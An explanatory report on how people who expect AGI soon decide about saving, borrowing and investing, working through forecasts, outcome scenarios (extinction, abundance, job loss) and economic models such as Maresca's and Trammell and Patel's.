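# How people who expect AGI soon save, borrow and invest

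## Short timelines and the financial terms needed to discuss them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Some researchers, company heads and forecasters expect it within a few years. Anyone who believes them has reason to reconsider ordinary decisions about money, such as how much to put into a pension, whether to pay off a mortgage early, which shares to hold and what career to train for. Standard advice on these decisions assumes that the next forty years will be roughly like the last forty.

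Nate Soares no longer makes that assumption. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended, and he co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "I do not save for retirement right now," he said on a podcast in October 2026. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he still has the 401(k) he opened at Google but has paid nothing into it for about ten years. A 401(k) is a tax-favored retirement account that American employers offer. The podcast host asked whether he saw more than a 50% chance that humans won't be around in ten years. Soares answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point."

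The detail about the 401(k) is weaker evidence than it looks. Workers contribute to a 401(k) from wages paid by the employer that runs it, and Soares left Google in 2014, so his contributions would have ended whatever he believed about AI. The stronger evidence is that he saves nothing for retirement now, even though he does not think disaster is certain. TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026) quotes him as saying that people "could absolutely still stop this race". His estimate of "more than 50%" may also leave a nearly even chance that he is alive in 2036 and needs money. Daniel Ellsberg, who lived to 92, turned down a generous pension plan in his twenties because he expected nuclear war, according to a passage of his memoir quoted in Nielsen's *No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner* (2026).

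The case raises the questions of how a forecast like this should change a person's finances, and what others can infer about the forecaster's real beliefs from whether they make that change. The second answer depends on the first, because an AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2029 and keeps paying into a pension looks insincere only if the prediction is a reason to stop.

### How soon forecasters expect AGI

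People have *short timelines* if they think AGI will probably arrive within about ten years. Many sources use the term *transformative AI* where others say AGI. Strictly, the term means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. AGI could exist without transforming the economy, for instance if it cost too much to run or if laws kept it out of most workplaces. Wages and share prices respond to the economic change, so the date of the transformation matters more to savers than the date a laboratory announces AGI.

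The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has one of the shortest timelines of late 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, dated November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive during 2027. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

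Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the revision was an estimate by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, that progress at Anthropic is now roughly twice as fast as in the past, with AI causing most of the speed-up. Kokotajlo's August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large an AI-driven acceleration by November. That is a reason to take the new forecast seriously, but also to avoid relying on it too heavily, because a date that moves by about a year within three months is a shaky basis for a 30-year commitment.

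Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, has a slightly longer timeline. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, and that by AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

Larger panels give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert's central date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.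 Superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events, said 2047.

These timelines are not short, but they give even savers who reject every Silicon Valley forecast a reason to think about AGI. Multiplying the panel's figures gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, though medians from different questions do not strictly combine. A person who is 35 today and plans to retire at 67 will stop work in 2058, so by these figures there is about an even chance that AGI arrives during that person's working life.

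Gary Marcus, a New York University psychologist and longtime critic of the AI industry, says that AGI will not arrive in 2027. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*, a Turkish news report from December 2026, he told a conference in Dubai that current systems lack reliability and deep understanding. Taken literally, his claim is modest, since Hassabis's estimate of two to three years also extends past 2027, and even the AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that full white-collar automation comes after 2027. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who now runs AMI Labs, has a broader objection. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, quotes him in Seoul as saying that outside mathematics and software, today's AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, and that progress will come gradually, field by field, though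 he gave no date.

People who expected fast AI progress have recently made the more accurate forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18. Applying the same ratio to Hassabis's two to three years would give a range of two to nine. This extrapolation is loose, because the rule comes from predictions a few months out and nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI itself. Still, the panel's central date of 2050 comes from the kinds of forecasters who have recently underestimated progress, so it probably deserves less weight.

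### Four outcomes

AGI could leave savers in very different financial positions, so deciding what to do with money takes more than an expected arrival date. Four simplified outcomes cover most of the argument.

In the *ordinary outcome*, AGI does not arrive before retirement, and jobs, pensions and markets work much as they do now. Savings still support people in retirement, and a person who did not save is poor in old age.

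In the *extinction outcome*, which the sources often call "doom", AI kills everyone, so people get no benefit from money they haven't spent. Experts bitterly disagree about how likely this is. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, notes that of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are deeply concerned about AI's risks. Hinton said in 2025 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI seizing control, according to TechSpot. That is well below Soares's "more than 50%", though AI seizing control is not the same as everyone dying.

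The *shared-abundance outcome* is one in which AGI makes society very rich and nearly everyone receives enough, regardless of their savings. In January 2026, Elon Musk told people not to worry about retirement. His reason, as Pujol (2026) observes in *Je n’épargne pas pour ma retraite*, was the opposite of Soares's, but both imply that money saved for old age does little good.

In the *job-loss outcome*, by contrast, people need savings more than under ordinary conditions. AGI replaces most paid work and wages may never return, while wealth stays private, so people depend on what they own. Soares gives this possibility little weight. "I am not really an AI job apocalypse guy," he said in the October interview. "I'm an AI kills all humans guy." A colleague with the same timeline who feared unemployment more than death would have good reason to save more than ever.

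Some combination of these four cases is also possible, such as ten years of mass unemployment followed by generous public payments. Combinations matter, but the four cases on their own are enough to show why two people with the same timeline can sensibly do opposite things.

### Why people save

People save mainly to move spending from years when they earn a lot to years when they earn little. Suppose a worker earns $60,000 a year for 40 years and then lives for 20 years on a state pension of $15,000. Without savings, the worker's spending drops by three quarters at retirement. Saving $15,000 a year builds up $600,000, which adds $30,000 to each year of retirement and keeps spending at $45,000 throughout (leaving out tax and interest). For the same reason, it makes sense for a medical student who expects a large salary to borrow. People therefore have a reason to save less if they expect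 AGI to make everyone rich, and more if they expect to lose their careers at 45.

The *marginal value of money* is how much one more dollar improves a person's life in a given outcome. It shrinks as people get richer. An extra $1,000 may pay the heating bill for someone who lives on $15,000 a year and go unnoticed by someone who lives on $150,000. Economists often model this value as proportional to 1/c^gamma, where c is the amount a person spends in a year. If gamma is 1, a dollar does four times as much good for someone who spends $15,000 a year as for someone who spends $60,000. If gamma is 2, it does sixteen times as much.

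Gamma also measures *risk aversion*, or how strongly a person prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. If each further dollar matters less, losing $30,000 hurts more than gaining $30,000 helps. Suppose a coin flip decides whether someone lives on $30,000 or $90,000 a year. The average is $60,000, but a person with a gamma of 1 would accept as little as $52,000 for certain instead, and a person with a gamma of 2 would accept as little as $45,000.

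Gamma has a large effect on how much an unlikely outcome should count. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of ending up on $15,000 a year and a 90% chance of staying at $60,000. With gamma at 2, an extra dollar is worth 16 times as much to them at the lower income. The 10% chance therefore contributes more to the expected value of a saved dollar than the 90% chance does (0.1 × 16 = 1.6, against 0.9 × 1 = 0.9). This is why prudent people plan largely around the futures in which they would be poor, even when they expect to be comfortable.

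Savings also grow. *Compound returns* are returns on earlier returns, and most of them come late. At 5% a year above inflation, $1,000 grows to $4,322 in thirty years, earning $629 in the first decade and $1,669 in the third. Someone who plans for only ten years expects little of this growth, and gives up most of it if they turn out to have longer.

Economists also study what market interest rates imply about AGI, since people who expected either death or riches would save less, which would push rates up. This report is about individual decisions, and an individual has to take those rates as given.

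### Borrowing, options and hedges

*Leverage* means investing with borrowed money, or with contracts that magnify gains and losses in the same way. An investor with $100,000 who borrows another $100,000 can hold $200,000 of shares. Before interest, a 20% rise in the shares increases the investor's own stake by 40%, a 20% fall shrinks it by 40%, and a 50% fall wipes it out.

The lender usually acts well before that point. A *margin call* is a demand for more cash or collateral after a leveraged investment falls, backed by the threat of a forced sale. If the lender requires the investor's own stake to be at least 30% of the holding's value, a fall of about 29% triggers the call in this example. An investor without spare cash then has to sell at a low price and misses any recovery. This is a particular danger for people with short timelines, who may be right about where AI is heading and still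 go broke before their investments pay off.

Options limit the buyer's loss to the price paid for them. A *call option* is the right to buy an asset at a fixed price until a set date, and a *put option* is the right to sell on the same terms. Suppose a share trades at $100, and $5 buys the right to purchase it for $150 at any time in the next two years. If the share reaches $250 by then, the option is worth $100, twenty times its cost. If the share never passes $150 in that time, the buyer loses the $5. Because options expire, the buyer has to be right about timing as well as direction. If the boom comes a month too late, the call option pays nothing.

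An investment that rises with AI can also be a *hedge* rather than a bet. A hedge is an investment held because it pays off when something else a person depends on does badly, as fire insurance pays off when a house burns down. Most people of working age depend on their *human capital*, the value of their future earnings from work. A 35-year-old who earns $60,000 and has 30 working years ahead has $1.8 million in wages to come, before any discount for the wait, and probably far less than that in the bank. If AI threatens those wages, the person might hold *AI-exposed assets*, investments whose value depends heavily on AI progress, such as shares in AI labs, chipmakers, data centers and power suppliers. Suppose a programmer will earn $80,000 if the job survives and $20,000 if it goes. A holding that loses $5,000 in the first case and gains $30,000 in the second changes those totals to $75,000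 and $50,000. The programmer could want that trade without thinking AGI is likely, as long as they fear losing the job and have good reason to think the shares would pay off if that happened.

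## Which futures a financial decision should plan for

Anyone making a financial decision that depends on AGI can start by listing the possible outcomes, giving each a probability, and asking in which of them an extra dollar would matter.

The four outcomes do not cover every possibility. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also models futures in which AI takes control and humanity dies out only later, or survives in a permanently worse condition. A saver can sort these cases by what a dollar would buy. If people live in poverty under an AI that respects private property, savings help them much as they would in the job-loss outcome. If the AI takes everything, savings are worth no more than under extinction.

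### The value of one more dollar saved

Suppose a person can either spend a dollar today or save it. Spending it brings the marginal value of money at today's standard of living. Saving it brings an amount that depends on the outcome: the dollar grows by some return, and each resulting dollar has the marginal value of money in that outcome. Multiplying by the outcome's probability and adding up gives the expected value of saving. The person should save the dollar if

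1/c₀^gamma < the sum, over all outcomes, of p × R × 1/c^gamma

Here c₀ is what the person spends in a year now, p is the probability of an outcome, and in that outcome R is what a saved dollar becomes and c is what the person would spend in a year. Each dollar saved makes the person slightly poorer today and slightly richer later, so the left side rises and the right side falls. The person should stop saving more when the two sides are equal. This version leaves out impatience, heirs and gifts to others.

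If everyone is dead, the outcome adds nothing to the sum, and if everyone is rich, it adds very little because consumption, c, is so large. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) apply the same logic to whole economies, and Denkenberger's *How much money should we be saving for retirement* applies it to individual savers.

### An illustrative saver

A 35-year-old saver who plans to retire at 65 might give the ordinary outcome a probability of 15%, extinction 30%, shared abundance 30% and job loss 25%. These assumed probabilities represent someone who finds short timelines convincing but not certain. They imply an 85% chance of AGI before the saver retires in 2056, while the expert panel's figures imply about 50%. Savings matter in the ordinary and job-loss outcomes, which together have a probability of 40%.

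The table below applies the rule to this saver, assuming current spending of $50,000 a year, a gamma of 1, investment returns of 5% a year above inflation in every outcome, and AGI in ten years if it arrives at all. The spending levels in the table are placeholders because economists and forecasters disagree about what money would be worth after AGI.

| Outcome | Probability | $1 saved becomes | Yearly spending | Value of a dollar (today = 1) | Added to the sum |
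|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15% | $4.32 | $25,000 | 2 | 1.30 |
| Extinction | 30% | nothing of use | none | 0 | 0 |
| Shared abundance | 30% | $1.63 | $1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Job loss | 25% | $1.63 | $20,000 | 2.5 | 1.02 |

The sum is 2.34, so the next dollar is worth more than twice as much saved as spent, even though there is a 60% chance that saving it will do the saver almost no good. If the ordinary outcome were certain, the sum would be 8.64, so the saver's beliefs about AI remove nearly three quarters of the value of saving. With a gamma of 2, the sum would be 5.14, because a more cautious person gives more weight to being poor. How much to save in total also depends on income, pensions and tax.

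### Acting as if the world survives

Some people who think extinction is likely plan their finances as if it will not happen. They argue that no financial decision can help them if everyone dies, so they may as well choose whatever works best if people live. This argument is sound for only some decisions.

It works for choosing between investments. Suppose an ordinary fund turns $1 into $3 in the ordinary outcome and $1 in the job-loss outcome, and an AI fund does the reverse. This example assumes that a dollar is worth twice as much as today in both outcomes, and it leaves out the tiny contribution from shared abundance. The AI fund is better for the illustrative saver, because a dollar in it is worth 2 × (0.15 × 1 + 0.25 × 3) = 1.8, while a dollar in the ordinary fund is worth 2 × (0.15 × 3 + 0.25 × 1) = 1.4.

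If the saver raises the probability of extinction from 30% to 65%, the probability of every other outcome halves, and the two values fall to 0.7 and 0.9. The AI fund is still better by the same ratio, because the chance of survival multiplies both values. But both are now below 1, so the saver should spend the next dollar today. Money already locked in a pension should stay in the AI fund.

So the chance of survival affects the choice between saving and spending, because people can enjoy today's spending even if the world later ends, but it doesn't affect the choice between two investments. A saver who ignored the chance of extinction in both decisions would use 2.6 (0.9 divided by the 35% chance of survival) instead of 0.9, and would keep saving when they should stop.

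A former employee of Soares's institute makes the same distinction in *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* (2026). The writer and their spouse sold their OpenAI equity in 2025, mostly because they thought it would probably be worthless if they were alive to enjoy the money in 2040. Their choice is the opposite of the AI fund in the example because they assumed that different investments would do well if people survive. Someone who expects ordinary people to live but lose their jobs while AI companies own most of the economy would have reason to keep the shares.

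The same writer uses the overall odds of survival to decide how much to invest instead of enjoying life now, and reports "playing a lot of video games". The writer also advises that "even doomers should plant some trees", and has planted two avocados, which usually take about a decade to bear fruit.

Economists have long used similar mathematics for ordinary mortality. In *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, Barro and Friedman (1977) weight the satisfaction from spending in each period of life by the probability of being alive to enjoy it, then add up the results. They show that an uncertain lifespan gives people no reason to spend early if they can buy fairly priced annuities and life insurance. An annuity pays only while its owner is alive. If half of a group will die before retirement, each member can pay in $1 and each survivor can take out $2, before interest. The doubled payment offsets the 50%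 chance of dying before receiving it.

This arrangement does not work for extinction. Annuities pay survivors extra from the money left by those who die, but in an extinction everyone dies together, and if it never happens, there are no deaths from it to fund extra payments. Higher interest rates could compensate savers if lenders generally shared their fears, but a saver who is much more worried than most lenders does not get that compensation and has to account for the full risk.

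### Two ways to misuse the probabilities

*Rational retirement plans*, a LessWrong discussion, contains both common mistakes. The opening post argues that superintelligence will probably arrive within 20 years and will either kill everyone or let anyone live like the wealthy on very little money. It therefore advises people to plan only for the next 20 years, which means planning for the most likely outcome and ignoring the rest. Several replies asked what happens if the prediction is wrong, and pointed out that reaching retirement age with nothing is very unpleasant. A commenter on another forum post, *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, likewise favors contributing because people will want money when they retire if the status quo roughly continues.

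For the illustrative saver, the two most likely outcomes are extinction and shared abundance, at 30% each. Planning for either one means saving nothing and accepting a 40% chance of needing money and not having it. The result of planning for the most likely outcome also depends on how the saver groups the outcomes. If the saver combines the ordinary and job-loss outcomes into one called "savings matter", that becomes the most likely outcome at 40%, and planning for it means saving, even though the saver's beliefs haven't changed.

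Optimists can also make the mistake of planning only for the outcome they think most likely. One commenter on *You will be OK*, a post reassuring people who worry about AI, objected that an outcome being more than 50% likely does not justify neglecting the others. Another suggested that the title should have been "act like you will be OK".

Someone replying to the LessWrong post makes the opposite mistake of counting only the futures in which the saver survives. They reason that people can experience only those futures, so even someone who gives extinction a 99% probability should prepare for retirement in the remaining 1%. But the saver gives up spending today whether or not they survive. With a 1% chance of survival and thirty years of growth at 5%, saving makes sense only if a dollar is worth at least 23 times as much in retirement as today. For someone with a gamma of 1 who now spends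 $50,000 a year, that is true only if they would have less than about $2,200 a year to spend in retirement.

### Uncertain forecasts and missed dates

The saver's 85% is itself uncertain, but for a single decision only the average matters. Someone who finds a 10% and a 50% chance of extinction equally plausible can use 30%. The same averaging can combine forecasters who disagree. If the saver gives 70% weight to people who are practically sure that AGI will arrive by 2056 and 30% weight to the panel, whose figures imply about 50%, the result is 85%. The AI Futures Project does something similar in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which runs several forecasting methods separately and combines them in a weighted mixture.

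The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that most people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of picking the side they find more convincing, since well-informed experts disagree too much to justify a narrow range. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI but could not rule out its arrival within nine months. He added that broad uncertainty does not permit people to choose whichever timeline is most convenient. Someone who dislikes saving could easily do that by citing early dates to skip a pension contribution and late dates to put off paying a credit card bill.

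Conditional forecasts also need to be weighted by the probability of the condition. The former institute employee, asked in the comments whether doom was nearly certain, put it at roughly 99% if Anthropic used AI to build successively better AI within a year, but gave that event a 10% to 20% chance. A reader who noticed only the 99% would greatly overestimate the near-term risk. This route to extinction contributes about 10 to 20 percentage points to the total risk, and the former employee found the risk from other routes hard to estimate.

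Uncertainty matters more when people can revise their decisions. Suppose that 60 of the saver's 85 percentage points for AGI fall within the next ten years, and that the split between extinction, abundance and job loss is the same whenever AGI comes. If the saver reaches 45 without AGI, those 60 points disappear and the other 40 are scaled up to 100%. The ordinary outcome rises from 15% to 37.5%, and the chance that savings will matter rises from 40% to 56%, even though the saver has not changed their mind about AI. If AGI's failure to arrive also makes them trust the forecasters less, the chance that savings will matter rises further. A dollar saved at 45 has only 20 years to grow, and reaches $2.65 instead of $4.32, so saving nothing until the forecast fails would be costly to reverse.

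Past predictions of catastrophe give some reason for doubt. Staff at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked on nuclear strategy, made no retirement contributions because they expected to die before they could use the money. Religious groups have set many dates for Judgment Day. This record is weaker evidence than it appears, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction, and a person who correctly saw a 30% risk would still survive 70% of the time. But it does show that people who were confident of catastrophe have often lived longer than they expected and still needed money.

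### Mowshowitz's advice to the worried

The RAND story appears in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI. Mowshowitz considered it very likely that AGI, if it came soon, would destroy everything of value. He still told readers that "Normal Life is Worth Living" and that they should do "most (but not all)" of the retirement saving they otherwise would. He advised against large debts other than a mortgage and suggested doing the most important things on a bucket list sooner.

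Some of his reasons fit the rule directly. A normal future could still happen, and in some radically changed futures it would be very important to start with capital. Other reasons concern the present. People who are unprepared for a normal future worry about it, as do their families, and they find it harder to admit a mistake once they have staked everything on being right. Saving helps avoid these problems now, even if the world later ends, which justifies saving somewhat more than the table's calculation would.

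Mowshowitz also claims that moving spending forward brings rapidly decreasing returns, and a simple calculation supports him. Suppose a person with a gamma of 1 has $2 million to spend over 40 years, earns no interest, and sees a 50% chance that everyone dies after ten years. If they ignore the risk and spend evenly, they can spend $50,000 a year. The best plan is to spend $80,000 a year for the first ten years and $40,000 a year after that, which is as good for them as spending evenly with 5.6% more each year. Spending $140,000 a year for the first ten years would leave $20,000 a year for the last thirty, which is as bad for them as spending evenly with 13% less each year.

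In 2023 he thought a normal future was plausible partly because AI systems might run out of training data and stay at roughly the same level. That reason is weaker after three more years of rapid progress. His other reason, that regulation and similar barriers might keep AI out of much of the economy, still holds, and so does the case for holding capital in a changed world.

Mowshowitz answers critics who say that people worried about AI should prove it by abandoning normal life. He thinks it is fair to check whether someone who says the world will definitely end soon acts accordingly, but that much normal behavior still makes sense for someone who says it might end at an unknown date. He warns against permanently giving up options just to satisfy these critics.

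### Whether planning for survival is self-deception

People who expect disaster can plan for survival without living in a fantasy, because planning for an outcome does not require believing it will happen. *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* uses the example of a hiker who hears that there is a 10% chance of rain and takes an umbrella while still expecting sunshine. Similarly, a saver can expect extinction and contribute to a pension, provided that the full probability of extinction stays in the calculation. Someone who instead says "if we all die, nothing I do matters, so I will assume we live" has adopted a comfortable belief without evidence.

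The objection is stronger when people make several such assumptions in a row. The saver in the example might assume survival, which they think is 70% likely, then that money will still matter, which leaves 40%, and then that jobs and pensions will continue as now, which leaves 15%. Each assumption seems harmless, but the saver ends up planning for a future that they think has an 85% chance of not happening.

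Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pathogens, writes in *Personal AI Planning* that he expects AI could bring serious changes within two to five years. He takes this seriously at work, but he still saves for retirement, books dance performances a year or more ahead, and raises his children largely for "the world of the recent past". He reasons that very capable AI would probably make everyone rich or dead, so his personal choices matter most if AI turns out no more transformative than the internet.

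That reasoning leaves out the job-loss outcome, which the saver in the example gives more weight than the ordinary one. A pension fund may help in both outcomes, but a career plan or long financial commitment that would have worked in the recent past may not. Kaufman makes some allowance for this. If his children were older, he would think hard about AI before advising them on careers. He also suspects that buying solar panels, which tied up money he could have kept invested, may have been a mistake.

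## What money may be worth after AGI

The value of a saved dollar after AGI depends on how much it has grown, whether its owner can still claim it, and how well the owner would live without it. People who disagree about whether money will matter are often thinking about different factors. Elon Musk expects everyone to live so well that savings add nothing. Philip Trammell, a Stanford economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, expect investments to grow enormously while wages shrink in importance. Others doubt that anyone will get to keep their property.

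### Living from ownership

Most workers can live without much capital because businesses need their labor. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, December 2025) uses hammers to explain why. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so as people accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and each pair of hands earns more. Saving by the rich therefore raises wages. In developed countries, owners of capital have historically received only 20% to 40% of national income.

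If robots can do the work that people do now, owners can keep adding them without running short of workers, and Trammell and Patel expect the owners' share of income to approach 100%. Most people own very little that would earn them part of that income. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and the poorest half hold 1% of publicly traded shares. Roughly half of that group's assets are real estate, usually their homes. Trammell and Patel consider a cheap house an especially poor way to share in the income of an automated economy, because it plays no part in making robots, computers or energy.

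Automation could also stop people from working their way up. Money is a poor substitute for talent today. Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin two years before SpaceX was founded and had far more money, but SpaceX pulled ahead. Investors therefore have to give talented people good pay or a share of the company. If anyone with enough computing power could run a thousand copies of the best AI engineer, investors would no longer need human founders, and people without capital would have nothing to offer investors. Governments would also have less reason to look after citizens whose work they no longer needed, although voters might still insist on it. On this view, savings from today's wages are valuable because people may never be able to earn that money again.

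In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could raise capital owners' share of income but doubts that it will reach 100%. He says that would require one of two extreme conditions. Either people have no comparative advantage in any task, or returns on capital stay high enough to attract more saving forever, however much capital already exists. Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet because it quickly makes machines obsolete, and investors want compensation for that loss. He thinks the owners' share could settle at 50%, 60% or 70%.

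Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, expects some paid work to remain after AGI because people want other people. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (2026), he notes that farming employed 81% of Americans in 1810 and 1% two centuries later, while new kinds of work appeared. The precedent is weak because AGI, by definition, could also do nearly all the new intellectual work. His better argument is that audiences, art buyers and lovers may prefer a human even when a machine performs as well.

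Workers won't necessarily become poor if their share of income falls. If labor's share drops from 60% to 30% while output per person quadruples, average pay doubles. Trammell and Patel accept that wages could be very high in an automated economy. Their argument gives good reason to expect people without capital to fall far behind those who own it, but it shows that savings are vital for old age only if people without capital also end up with too little to live on.

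### Maresca's race for AI labor

In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Caleb Maresca of New York University builds a model in which the prospect of AI makes people save far more. Households start with equal wealth and the same beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive. When it does, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and AI takes over all labor. The wages people used to earn then go to whoever controls the AI. The total amount of labor stays fixed, so one household can get more AI workers only if others get fewer.

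Each household's wealth on the day of arrival decides how much AI labor it gets:

household's AI labor = (its wealth ÷ average wealth)^lambda, scaled so that the shares add up to the fixed total

If lambda is 0, every household gets the same amount. If lambda is 1, a household that is 10% richer than another gets 10% more, and if lambda is 2, it gets 21% more. Maresca does not say whether markets or politics would produce this division.

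A household that invests another dollar gets the usual return plus a better claim on AI labor if AI arrives. For arrival in the following year, the claim is worth

p × (lambda/k) × the sum, over all later years, of β^i × w × u′(c)

Here p is the probability that AGI arrives that year, k is the household's wealth, w is what a unit of AI labor earns i years later, and u′(c) is the value of an extra dollar at that year's spending. The factor β, set at 0.99, discounts each year of waiting by 1%.

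This prize is very large because households keep their allotment forever. Maresca sets gamma at 1, so if spending and AI earnings both grow by 30% a year, the value of each extra dollar falls as fast as AI earnings rise. The two effects cancel, and all the later years together are worth about 99 times the starting year's AI earnings. With gamma at 2, the same rough calculation gives a multiple of about three, because extra money is worth much less to people who are already becoming rich.

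The households' attempts to win a larger share of AI income also cancel out. Suppose two households have $100,000 each, lambda is 1, and AI labor will earn $200,000 a year in total. If neither saves more, each will receive $100,000 a year. If one saves an extra $10,000, it will own 52% of the wealth and receive about $105,000 a year. The other household has the same incentive, and if both save the extra $10,000, each will again receive $100,000 a year. Both will have given up spending without gaining a larger share. They will still own the extra capital, but its return falls as everyone accumulates more.

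Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. All the households would be better off if they agreed to save less, but each has a reason to save more. In equilibrium, where no household can do better by changing only its own plan, they all save heavily and end up with equal shares.

Maresca calculated what interest rates would be in the first year under two sets of forecasts. One was based on the views of the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, and the other on Metaculus, a forecasting website whose users gave more weight to early dates.

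| How AI labor depends on wealth | 1-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | 1-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (lambda = 0) | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| In proportion (lambda = 1) | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| More than in proportion (lambda = 2) | 10.50% | 12.88% | 17.70% | 14.11% |
| Much more than in proportion (lambda = 4) | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

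With lambda at 1, households begin by saving about 80% of everything the economy produces. Interest rates stay high, even though so much saving would normally lower them, because only capital counts toward a household's claim on AI labor, and loans do not. A household that lends money gives up a larger claim, so it demands a high rate.

These results depend on the assumption that wealth on the day AGI arrives determines who gets the AI labor. Without that assumption, when lambda is 0, one-year interest rates stay near 3% and households spend more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years, because they expect to be much richer later and want to enjoy some of that wealth early. The timelines, growth and automation are the same in both cases, so changing only the rule for dividing the gains turns heavy saving into overspending.

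Maresca calls the saving rates "admittedly extreme" and expects borrowing limits, differing beliefs and gradual automation to moderate them. The assumption that the supply of AI labor is fixed is a bigger weakness. Companies can build more AI systems, and if people could buy these systems after AGI arrived, being poor when it arrived would matter less. Maresca leaves that possibility to future research.

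Unlike the model's households, most people are not yet saving to win AI labor, so someone who starts early might keep an advantage that would disappear if everyone joined in. But real households also start with very unequal wealth. With lambda at 2, a household with a tenth of the average wealth gets a hundredth as much AI labor as a household with average wealth, and doubling its savings would raise that only to a twenty-fifth.

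### Cheap goods and shared gains

Musk's reason for not saving is similar to Maresca's, but doesn't involve a race. "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years," he said on a podcast in January 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* that he expects AI to surpass the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030 and humanoid robots eventually to outnumber people. Everyone would then receive a "universal 'you can have whatever you want' income" and better medical care than anyone can get now. Terzo (2026) reports in *Elon Musk, Worth More Than $900 Billion, Says Saving for Retirement Is Pointless* that Musk, whose fortune Bloomberg had recently put at $924 billion, said again on October 29 that saving for the distant future is pointless.

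Musk predicts both that goods will be very cheap and that everyone will have an income. The second prediction matters much more to savers. Suppose someone in the job-loss outcome has a fixed income of $20,000 a year and all prices fall by 90%. A saved dollar then buys ten times as much, but the person's income already buys what $200,000 buys today. If gamma is 1, each extra purchase matters a tenth as much, so the saved dollar is worth the same as before. If gamma is 2, each extra purchase matters a hundredth as much, so the saved dollar loses 90% of its value. Someone with no income needs savings however cheap goods become.

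Financial planners who reply to Musk mostly question whether everyone would share in the gains. In GOBankingRates' *Elon Musk Says You Don’t Need To Worry About Saving for Retirement*, the insurance broker Danny Ray says that access to cheap services would still depend on the law and on who controls the technology. Kaveh Vahdat, who runs an AI company, agrees with Musk that AI could exceed collective human intelligence by 2030, but compares Musk's advice to telling people not to save because America's GDP is $30 trillion.

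Some people could also become poorer before the gains reach them. In *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?* (2026), Varghese imagines a worker in the United Arab Emirates whose bills fall by 100 dirhams a month while shorter hours cut their pay by 400. If that worker plans to retire abroad, it is unclear which country would pay them Musk's universal income. Nash Riggins of Barchart, a financial website, warns that mass underemployment could come long before any abundance.

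Paying for a universal income might be easy. If AGI raised output per person twentyfold, a 5% tax on that output would give everyone as much as today's average output per person. In *Dos Capital*, his reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly thinks a very small tax could support every living person in great comfort. But he also thinks people without capital or valuable labor would starve if governments left everything to markets.

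Collecting the tax could be harder. Trammell and Patel point out that investors can avoid a high-tax country by putting their new investment elsewhere. The low-tax country would have twice as much capital after about a decade if capital earns 5% a year, and within a year if it earns 100%. But a government would no longer need to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work, and a tax as low as 5% would give investors little reason to leave.

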